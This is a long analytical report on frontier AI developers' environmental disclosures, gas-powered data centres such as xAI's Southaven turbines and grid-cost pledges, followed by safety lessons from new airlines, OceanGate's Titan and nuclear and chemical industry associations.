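Companies usually divide their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers the fuel they burn themselves, Scope 2 the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 mainly their suppliers and the use of their products. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reports that Google's Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 2% in 2025 even though its electricity use rose by 37%, and that Google credited its clean energy purchases. But ESG Dive reported that Scope 3 emissions, about 80% of the total, rose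 by 25%, mostly because of hardware manufacturing and data centre construction. These figures imply that Google's total emissions grew by about 18%.

As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions, promised to reach net zero or published a sustainability report, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. Both companies were hiring staff for environmental reporting because a California law, SB 253, was due to require disclosure of Scope 1 and 2 emissions from November. The law applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue.

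Even then, the first reports could leave out most of the emissions. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and they may be able to count the emissions from its electricity as Scope 3, which California doesn't expect to require companies to report until 2027.

xAI has been just as quiet. Before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, it added water scarcity to the risks in its filing but did not address emissions. Investors used to expect more. Raimonde and Maxwell recall that the taxi-app company Lyft bought carbon offsets and committed to renewable energy before its own listing in 2019. Funds with an environmental or social focus attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025. xAI had little reason to copy Google's reporting when investors were no longer asking for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no reports for it to copy.

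### Google's prompt and Mistral's reply

In 2025 Google and Mistral each published figures for a single answer from their chatbots.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt in the Gemini apps, May 2025 | 400-token reply from the assistant Le Chat |
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | Not given |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres |
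| Emissions from electricity | After subtracting clean energy purchases | Based on the local grid |
| Training | Left out | Reported in a separate total |
| Users' devices | Left out | Left out |

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power going to the machines that run Gemini, including those kept idle for surges in demand. They added cooling and other overheads and divided the total by the number of prompts, which gave 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. The AI chips used 0.14 of this, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and overheads 0.02. A narrower method that counted only busy chips in Google's most efficient data centres gave 0.10.

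To find the median, Google calculated the average energy use per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt. A small number of very demanding prompts therefore barely affects the median, although they may use a large share of the electricity.

To get the carbon figure, Google multiplied energy by 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average after subtracting clean energy purchases. This is the market-based method. The result is 0.023 grams, and making the hardware adds 0.010. The location-based method ignores such purchases and uses the average emissions of the local grids, which came to 345 grams per kilowatt-hour for Google. The same prompt would then cause

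0.00024 × 345 + 0.010 ≈ 0.093 grams

or about three times the published figure.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) used the location-based method and counted server manufacturing. Mistral's published carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but about 12 times if both use the location-based method. The remaining gap could come from longer answers, a larger model, dirtier grids, different accounting for hardware or less efficient machines. Without an energy figure from Mistral, nobody can tell how much each contributes.

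The water figures differ even more, by a factor of about 170. Google counted the fresh water that evaporates in cooling its data centres, but not the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that this second amount is typically far larger, and that among Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, only Meta discloses it. Mistral says its study follows the principle of including all significant upstream impacts, which probably explains much of the difference.

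Mistral also reported a total for Large 2 of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. About 18 billion replies, at 1.14 grams each, would emit the same amount. Mistral calls the total the footprint of training but also says it reflects 18 months of use, so readers can't separate training from use. The consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's environmental agency, worked on the study, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

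Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* criticised Mistral for leaving out its total energy use and energy mix, which are included in European reporting standards. Those standards apply to whole companies, whereas Mistral followed standards for a product's footprint. The omission still matters because anyone could use a figure in kilowatt-hours to recalculate the emissions for a different grid.

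OpenAI has published less. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres of water. Elsworth and colleagues, who work for a competitor, correctly objected that he did not explain what these numbers included.

A figure per prompt can also make a company's energy use look small. Answering a billion median Gemini prompts a day would take 240 megawatt-hours, an average of 10 megawatts, while xAI's Colossus 2 data centre needs more than 1,200 megawatts. Training, research and the most demanding requests, all of which Google's figure leaves out, account for much of the difference between such figures and the size of new data centres. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a study of a small speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, went further by counting early experiments, failed training runs and debugging.

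Google's figure also became outdated quickly, since the company measured a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over the year to May 2025. The main new disclosures in 2026 cover whole companies and individual sites. Axios reported, for example, that Microsoft began to publish power and water figures for individual data centre locations. Amazon, which has long run data centres but is new to frontier models, still does not disclose how much electricity it uses.

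### The turbines in Southaven

xAI trains Grok at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, but the data centre's main power site is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid could not supply enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable gas turbines, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The research firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,200-megawatt site would lose at least $1 billion for every month it waited for the grid.

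Mississippi's environmental regulator initially accepted the plan, treating the turbines in July 2025 as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The state let portable equipment run for up to a year without an air permit. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reported that the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026.

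The number of turbines grew during the dispute. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026, it counted at least 27, totalling 495 megawatts. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, used regulators' emails to put the number at 59. Regulators counted 69 that month, and Gaffney gives the plant's capacity as about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the largest power plants in Mississippi.

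xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side in June and argued that the case threatened national security because the military used Grok. Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's motion to dismiss on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The case continues, and The Vanguard USA reported that she had yet to rule on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

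By then xAI had agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to a report at the end of July (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). A permanent gas plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts will replace them. Mississippi approved the plant in March and upheld the permit in November after environmental campaigners appealed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, has also connected Colossus 2 to its grid (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Elon Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure.

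Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the temporary plant, told Gaffney that the noise kept her children awake and that she did not think her family could afford to move. xAI had put up a $7 million sound wall, but it did little to muffle the turbines. The NAACP estimated in its complaint that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with fine particles and formaldehyde. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

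Satellite measurements provide evidence independent of both sides in the lawsuit. Myers reports in *Study* that researchers estimated nitrogen oxide emissions since February had averaged about 19 times the level expected under the state permit. But the state wrote that permit for the permanent plant, so the difference may mainly reflect how much dirtier the temporary turbines are than the plant Mississippi approved.

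xAI handled the turbines much as it handled Grok's safety, by starting first and making corrections after others objected. It may be changing that order in Texas, where SpaceX has applied for approval of 35 more turbines, with a capacity of 748 megawatts, before building them, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center*.

### Gas at the established developers

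Anthropic, which leads the safety index, has also turned to gas. It took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to a Financial Times report described in Stan's *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (2026). It also rents computing power from SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, according to Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026).

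Climate Power, a campaign group, claims that Anthropic now has a larger air pollution footprint than xAI. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's contracted sites will come from gas burned on site, and most of the rest from fossil-fuel plants on the grid. In 2028, gas would supply 87% of the total and coal 11%. The resulting emissions would be 17 to 38 million tonnes a year, with a middle estimate of 32 million. The paper found renewable energy deals for Anthropic only in Norway and Canada.

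For comparison, Google, Microsoft and Meta together reported about 33 million tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions for 2025. Anthropic compares unfavourably partly because the methods differ. Better Data Center Project assumes that new demand makes gas and coal plants run more, whereas the three companies' figures use each grid's average mix, which includes nuclear and renewable power. Anthropic's total is also a forecast for sites that will mostly open later. A company report with electricity use for each site would resolve much of this, but Anthropic had not published one by August 2026.

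OpenAI has said that natural gas may be necessary in the near term but has not called it a preferred long-term source, according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*. Google has bought far more clean energy than the other two established developers, but gas plants will reportedly supply part of the power for its data centre in North Texas. All three therefore use gas or are prepared to. Their example would push a newcomer towards gas for its first large site, and so would a long wait for a grid connection.

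### Who pays for the grid

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills because utilities spread the cost of new power lines across everyone they serve, and because extra demand raises the price of electricity. Customers in seven states are covering $4.4 billion in transmission upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to address both by paying for all the grid upgrades its data centres needed, helping to bring new power generation online, and covering price increases until that generation was ready. Where it leases space in existing data centres, as it does from SpaceX, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices.

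On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a similar pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, and to pay for it whether or not they use it. xAI was the only signatory founded in 2023 or later. Anthropic, Mistral and Chinese developers did not sign.

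xAI therefore joined this practice on the same day as Google and OpenAI, in contrast to its late and incomplete adoption of safety testing. The pledge asked little that xAI was not already doing, however. A company that burns gas beside its data centre brings its own power and keeps most of the cost off other people's bills. The White House's summary of the terms sets no limit on emissions or noise, so the Southaven turbines are compatible with it.

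The pledge is also not a regulation. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue that state lawmakers, governors and utility commissions must turn it into enforceable rules. The companies agreed most readily to address electricity costs, a problem that money alone can solve, but Klaus and MacCarthy find that public opposition to data centres owes more to resource use, quality of life and AI itself than to those costs.

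### Where environmental practice comes from

Safety and environmental practices do not seem to spread together. Mistral came last in the safety index but published a life-cycle study of a large model, while Anthropic came first and had published no emissions figures a year later.

| Company | Company-wide emissions report by August 2026 | Figures for a model or prompt | Pledge on power costs |
|---|---|---|---|
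| Google | Yes | Median prompt, with method | White House pledge |
| OpenAI | No | Average prompt, without method | White House pledge |
| Anthropic | No | None known | Its own |
| xAI | No | None known | White House pledge |
| Mistral | Not part of its study | Life-cycle study | None known |

The developers that report most appear to have learned the practice outside frontier AI. Google published environmental reports years before it had a safety framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also report emissions and have net-zero goals, as large listed companies commonly do. Mistral worked with a French government agency on its study and used a French method for measuring AI's footprint. Kyutai is also French. Two cases are too few to show that a developer's country affects its reporting, but national institutions explain Mistral's study better than imitation of OpenAI or Anthropic does.

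Mistral also had a commercial reason to publish its study. It found that a model's footprint grows roughly in proportion to its size, and it suggested that public buyers consider size and efficiency. Mistral sells small models, so those criteria would favor it. The study can still be useful, and it includes numbers that critics could use against the company.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's and measure the electricity it uses, even if the developer publishes no report. Sasha Luccioni, whose Sustainable AI Group assesses models' climate effects, told Raimonde and Maxwell that her group uses open models as stand-ins for closed ones. The results depend heavily on the set-up. Elsworth and colleagues note that two ways of measuring the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave energy figures that differed sixfold. Researchers also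 cannot learn from a downloaded model how much electricity its developer used in training, or whether that electricity came from a wind farm or gas turbines.

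## How safe were newcomers to airlines and passenger submersibles?

The newest AI developers have existed for about three years, and nobody has a reliable accident rate for any of them. Airline accidents are much better documented. Until 1978, the US government controlled which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge. After Congress removed those controls, many new airlines started under the same safety rules as the established ones.

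### Twelve times the risk, or no clear difference

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, studied more than 30 US airlines and 80 international ones from 1977 to 1986. They measured death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight dies in a crash. To calculate it, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights.

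Passengers on the trunklines, the big airlines that dominated domestic routes before 1978, had about a 1 in 11 million risk of dying on a given flight. According to *Airline Safety*, the new jet carriers averaged twelve times that risk from 1979 to 1986, which cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. Yet most of the new carriers had perfect safety records. Even at the higher risk, someone who took one flight a day would have gone about 2,500 years, on average, before dying in a crash, compared with about 30,000 years on a trunkline.

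Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989), of the University of California at Berkeley, compared accident rates instead and found no clear difference between new and established airlines. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cited both pairs of researchers when it argued that flying with the major carriers had become much safer since deregulation. The two pairs agreed on that but disagreed about whether the newcomers had held the improvement back.

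Part of the disagreement comes from how rarely airliners crash. If new airlines were as safe as the trunklines, at one crash that kills everyone on board per 11 million flights, they would expect about 0.18 such crashes in 2 million flights. A single crash would make their measured risk 5.5 times the trunklines', and two would make it 11 times. Luck alone would produce at least one crash about 17% of the time, and at least two about 1.5% of the time. Barnett and Higgins found their twelvefold difference statistically significant, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it, but one crash more or fewer could have changed the multiple a great deal.

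The choice of measure also matters. Official accident counts include events in which one person breaks a bone and the aircraft is undamaged. Including these gives researchers more events, so a single crash affects the result less, but it counts a broken bone the same as a crash that kills a hundred people. New airlines could have accidents as often as established ones but more fatal ones, in which case both studies would be right.

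### What happened in an airline's first five years

In *Aviation Safety* (1996), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, compared 79 airlines in their first five years of operation with 203 established ones, using data from 1990 to 1994. It counted accidents, incidents (less serious events such as engine malfunctions), and enforcement actions, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts when it suspects an airline of breaking the rules.

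| Measure, 1990–94 | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuter airlines | Established commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents per 100,000 departures | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions per 100,000 departures | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Departures per FAA inspection | 20 | 66 | 113 | 108 |

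Overall, new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures and established ones had 0.36. About a third of that gap came from the type of flying rather than the airlines' newness. Most of the new airlines' flights were on small commuter aircraft, and commuter airlines had more accidents than large ones even when well established. If the new airlines had matched the established ones within each class, their overall rate would have been about 0.44.

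New and established commuter airlines had nearly the same accident rate. New large airlines had 4.5 times the rate of established ones, but GAO's figures imply that they had only four accidents in about 296,000 departures. At the established rate, they would have had 0.9 accidents on average, and four or more would happen by chance about 1% of the time. This is decent evidence of a real difference, but the 4.5 ratio is imprecise, since a fifth accident would have raised the new airlines' rate from 1.35 to 1.69 per 100,000 departures.

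The eightfold gap in enforcement actions is partly due to more frequent inspections. The FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones, and inspectors find more violations when they visit more often. Per inspection, new large airlines still drew about 2.6 times as many enforcement actions as established ones. Outsiders comparing AI developers face a similar problem, because a company that tests more and publishes the results will also have more known faults.

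New airlines' incident rates peaked after their first year. The rate for large new airlines more than tripled between the first and second years. The rate for new commuter airlines peaked in the third year, at twice the average for established airlines, and then fell. FAA officials had no study of the reasons, but suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. GAO suggested weak finances and contracted-out maintenance as other possible causes, but tested neither.

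Safety records also varied widely among new airlines. More than half had no incidents in the five years, while ten airlines accounted for three-quarters of the enforcement actions against new large carriers. GAO therefore warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Its incident rate through the end of 1994 was 40% above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the rest of that group.

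The FAA found problems when it looked closely at ValuJet. According to GAO, it found 35 violations in a detailed inspection in October 1994. ValuJet had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. It paid a fine of $8,500 for these two violations, which were the most serious. The FAA found 58 violations in a second inspection in September 1995. In February 1996 it put ValuJet under a special programme of scrutiny, and the programme's preliminary report on May 6 listed 130 findings about training, crew qualifications, procedures and maintenance.

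Five days later, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after taking off from Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began with oxygen generators, canisters that produce oxygen and a lot of heat through a chemical reaction. SabreTech, a ValuJet maintenance contractor, had removed them. AVweb's *Close-Up* explains that SabreTech's mechanics did not fit the required safety caps and that a stock clerk labelled the canisters "empty" without understanding the danger. The canisters were then loaded into the forward cargo hold.

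ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials, but the work it covered took place at a contractor, where nobody made sure that staff followed it. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), examined how both companies handled such materials. One of the causes it gave, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 N904VJ, Saturday 11 May 1996* reproduces, was ValuJet's failure to make sure that its own and its contractor's maintenance staff knew about the policy and had proper training. In Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, managers let the gap between policy and work persist because it suits them, but at ValuJet contracting out was enough to open the gap, whatever its managers intended.

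In June 1996, after another 30 days of intensive review, ValuJet agreed to stop flying. The FAA returned the airline's certificate in August, and ValuJet resumed flights on September 30 with up to nine aircraft. An FAA review of its own methods found that the agency inspected new and established airlines the same way, and recommended monitoring new ones more closely for at least their first five years.

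The FAA had received similar advice long before. GAO (1987) reported that the agency had cut its inspection force while the number of airlines was rising, and had shifted effort from inspecting existing airlines to certifying new ones. That year GAO also told the FAA to direct inspections towards airlines with warning signs. The FAA started building a computer system for this in 1991, but it was still three years from full operation when ValuJet crashed. The crash made the FAA act faster, but three years later GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) still found problems in the agency's newest inspection system.

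### OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, sold dives in small submersibles. It was new to an industry with far fewer rules than aviation, and at first it followed the customary ones. The American Bureau of Shipping had approved OceanGate's early submersible *Antipodes*. The bureau is a classification society, an independent body that sets technical standards for vessels and inspects them.

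According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Coast Guard officers stopped OceanGate from carrying paying passengers on *Antipodes* the way it wanted to. Coast Guard policy limited certified passenger submersibles to a depth of 150 feet, because emergency divers can go no deeper. Research vessels had no such limit and largely escaped inspection, so OceanGate then began calling its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". Some paid $20,000 for a trip that included one three-hour dive.

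OceanGate later operated the *Titan* without independent approval. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, argued that classification societies impeded innovation. The *Titan* had a new design, a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, whereas deep submersibles usually have a steel or titanium sphere to withstand the pressure. In 2019 OceanGate asked about registering the *Titan* in the Bahamas, but it dropped the idea after learning that the country required classification. It took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,800 metres down in international waters, without the vessel being registered in any country.

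In March 2018, industry specialists on a committee of the Marine Technology Society (2018) drafted a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and damage a safety record the industry had built over forty years. More than three dozen people signed it, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*. The society's board decided that the letter fell outside its by-laws, and the Coast Guard found that the society never formally sent it. Rush saw a draft anyway. When he telephoned the committee's chairman to say he was leaving the association, the chairman told him he had never paid to join.

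The letter weakens Rush's argument about innovation. The specialists agreed that a company with a new technology could prove its design by testing a prototype instead of following existing design rules. They asked only that a classification society review and witness the tests, so Rush could have kept his carbon-fibre hull if it had passed.

OceanGate had its own safety rules. Its safety manual had 155 pages, four of them about diving. The manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post. A dive was supposed to stop if staff counted three "strikes", or serious safety problems, but investigators found no dive that had stopped for this reason. The mission director formally had the authority to cancel a dive, but Rush, who was also the main pilot, overruled him.

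In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering stopped an expedition to the *Titanic* by refusing to approve the *Titan*'s first hull for the dives. Staff then found a large crack in the hull. OceanGate retired it and fired the director. The company built a second hull, and by the 2023 season it had no director of engineering. A former employee had also filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal workplace safety agency in 2018, and the Coast Guard criticised the agency for failing to investigate it in time.

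The second hull gave measurable signs of damage. Sensors recorded its strain, or how much it deformed under pressure. An undamaged hull should deform by about the same amount each time it reaches the same depth, but after a dive in July 2022 this hull no longer did. OceanGate plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change. The company's dive log also showed that the hull had become much noisier since 2021, which Rush himself had described as the sign to watch for. In the winter after the July dive, OceanGate left the *Titan* outdoors in Newfoundland through repeated freezing and thawing, although it had received a quote of $1,750 for a cover.

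On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board. Two later investigations support the Coast Guard's criticism of the engineering. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) calls OceanGate's engineering process inadequate. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that OceanGate never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its design assumed, so the company did not know how many dives the cylinder would survive.

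A short run of safe dives is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, though earlier dives to the wreck may have made the *Titan* seem safe. Even if each deep dive carried a 14% chance of disaster, a submersible would return safely from 20 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05. The *Titan*'s safe dives were even weaker evidence, because damage probably accumulated in its hull, making each dive more dangerous than the last.

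The disaster has led mostly to recommendations, not binding rules. The Coast Guard's investigators want US submersibles that carry anyone besides their owner to meet a recognised classification society's standards. They also want an updated policy with a clear way to certify new designs, since industry leaders told them the 150-foot limit may have encouraged companies to evade the rules. Canada issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles in April 2026, but its safety board points out that the bulletin is not enforceable.

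### How far the comparison with AI holds

ValuJet and OceanGate both departed from the safer practices of their industries, but different conditions allowed them to. ValuJet relied on contractors and grew faster than its inspectors could keep up with. OceanGate's chief executive rejected the industry's norm, and nobody enforced a binding rule against him. All four conditions have some counterpart in AI.

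Getting outside companies to follow safety practices is a particular problem for developers of open models. ValuJet's ban on hazardous cargo did not reach the contractor's clerk who labelled the canisters, and Mistral's safeguards may not reach a company that runs Mistral's model on its own servers. Mistral's position is harder because ValuJet knew who its contractor was and could have trained the staff, while Mistral has no list of everyone who has downloaded Large 4.

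After reviewing ValuJet, the FAA called for extra attention to airlines during their first five years. California's SB 53 does the opposite for AI developers, requiring the least of a start-up in its early years, while its revenue is small. An airline also needs the government's permission before its first flight, which no US state requires for a frontier model. But permission at the start would not be enough, because a company can change greatly afterward. ValuJet grew to more than twenty times its original size within two years of FAA approval.

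The submersible specialists' letter put normative pressure on OceanGate, but they had no way to enforce it, so Rush could ignore them and go on selling tickets. xAI responded a little more to criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2025, publishing its first model card within weeks. This may be because xAI had to consider customers and regulators in Europe, whereas OceanGate had already found a way around its regulators. These are only two cases, and publishing a card cost xAI far less than a hull certified by a classification society would have cost OceanGate.

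Rush's opinions were only part of the cause, because he had accepted classification while he still hoped it would help him carry passengers. The depth limit then left him no legal way to run the business he wanted. California's law is less likely to push developers into this kind of evasion, since it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

New airlines differ from new AI developers in two ways. ValuJet flew DC-9s, as established airlines did, so a crash could be just as deadly, whereas a new AI developer's model is usually weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and so less dangerous. Aviation also has long experience of which maintenance practices prevent crashes, so a new airline that copies an established one's practices can expect to become safer. Nobody has shown that a new AI developer becomes safer by copying an established developer's safety framework.

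The biggest difference is how soon people learn of a failure. Flight 592 crashed about ten minutes after take-off, ValuJet stopped flying within weeks, and the investigators published their report the following year. Regulators also had smaller failures to learn from. Official records contain about 14 incidents and 20 enforcement actions for every accident from 1990 to 1994, enough to reveal safety problems at some new airlines before anyone died.

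Some AI failures appear just as quickly, as when Grok praised Hitler in public. But if a model helped someone make a pathogen, months could pass before an outbreak, and investigators might never connect it with the model. Near misses are harder to count too, because California keeps developers' incident reports confidential and its definition of an incident excludes most near misses. A careless AI developer could therefore release models for years with an apparently clean record. The *Titan* is the closer parallel, because its damage built up unseen while it kept returning safely. OceanGate at least had strain readings that would have revealed the damage to anyone who plotted them against depth.

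## Have industry associations spread safety practices to newcomers?

The specialists who worried about OceanGate belonged to a professional society with no power over the company. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators built an association that could put real pressure on its members. Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had to make promises, but at first the programme did little to check them. Frontier AI developers have had an association, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023, but none of the newcomers founded that year or later has joined it.

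### Inspectors from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realised that an accident at any one plant could force every plant to close, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared danger. Every American company that ran a nuclear power plant joined INPO.

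The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of inspectors to each US nuclear plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know the equipment and the usual shortcuts. The industry helps develop the standards the inspectors apply, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps the report confidential. But chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where their peers learn who is doing badly. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, who said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

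A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs, because the industry's collective insurer considers the grade when setting them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they fixed particular problems. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the dispute and gave INPO more authority.

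In the adoption model described earlier, occasional inspections did little to discourage adopting practices only on paper. But INPO visits every plant, so a utility that does this is unlikely to go unnoticed.

### Peach Bottom

Even so, INPO could not always get plants to improve on its own. According to Rees, it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

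INPO then examined the company's recovery plan. In early 1988 it told the company's leaders that the plan would not work, because the problem was how senior management ran the company. The chairman and the president soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989.

INPO had seen the problem before the shutdown, but its criticism had much more effect once the plant was earning nothing and the NRC had to approve a restart. Rees argued that INPO's influence depends on the NRC in this way. Executives can more easily ignore a private report when nobody with legal power is likely to act on the same facts.

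It is hard to say how much INPO has improved safety overall. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

### New owners for old reactors

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with state-controlled prices transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

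*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at transferred reactors, relative to the change at reactors that utilities kept. For example, if both groups began with an average of 2 unplanned power changes a year, and the average later fell to 1.2 at the reactors that utilities kept and 1.0 at the transferred ones, the transferred reactors would have 17% fewer than expected from the trend at the other group.

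That was Hausman's estimate in an earlier version of the study, a chapter of *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). She also estimated that the transfers led to 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. The estimates for events such as fires were imprecise, but the data ruled out even a moderate increase.

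The new owners had a commercial reason to maintain their plants well. A reactor costs little to run once built, so each day of lost output is expensive. A regulated utility could often pass this cost on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices could not. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents.

Hausman could not observe the risk of a meltdown directly. Her results also don't measure INPO's effect, because INPO inspected both groups of reactors. Not all the owners were new to the business, since some were subsidiaries of the utilities and others, such as Entergy, owned several reactors. But the study shows that commercial owners can take over dangerous plants without making them less safe, at least when the inspectors and the regulator stay the same.

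### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. They assessed their own progress, and at first the association did not require outside checks.

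King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of its size and industry.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that an association without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work. The pressures to conform that DiMaggio and Powell described were present but too weak to prevent this.

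Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, had conflicting results on whether the programme worked. Both used statistical methods meant to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not.

The first, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

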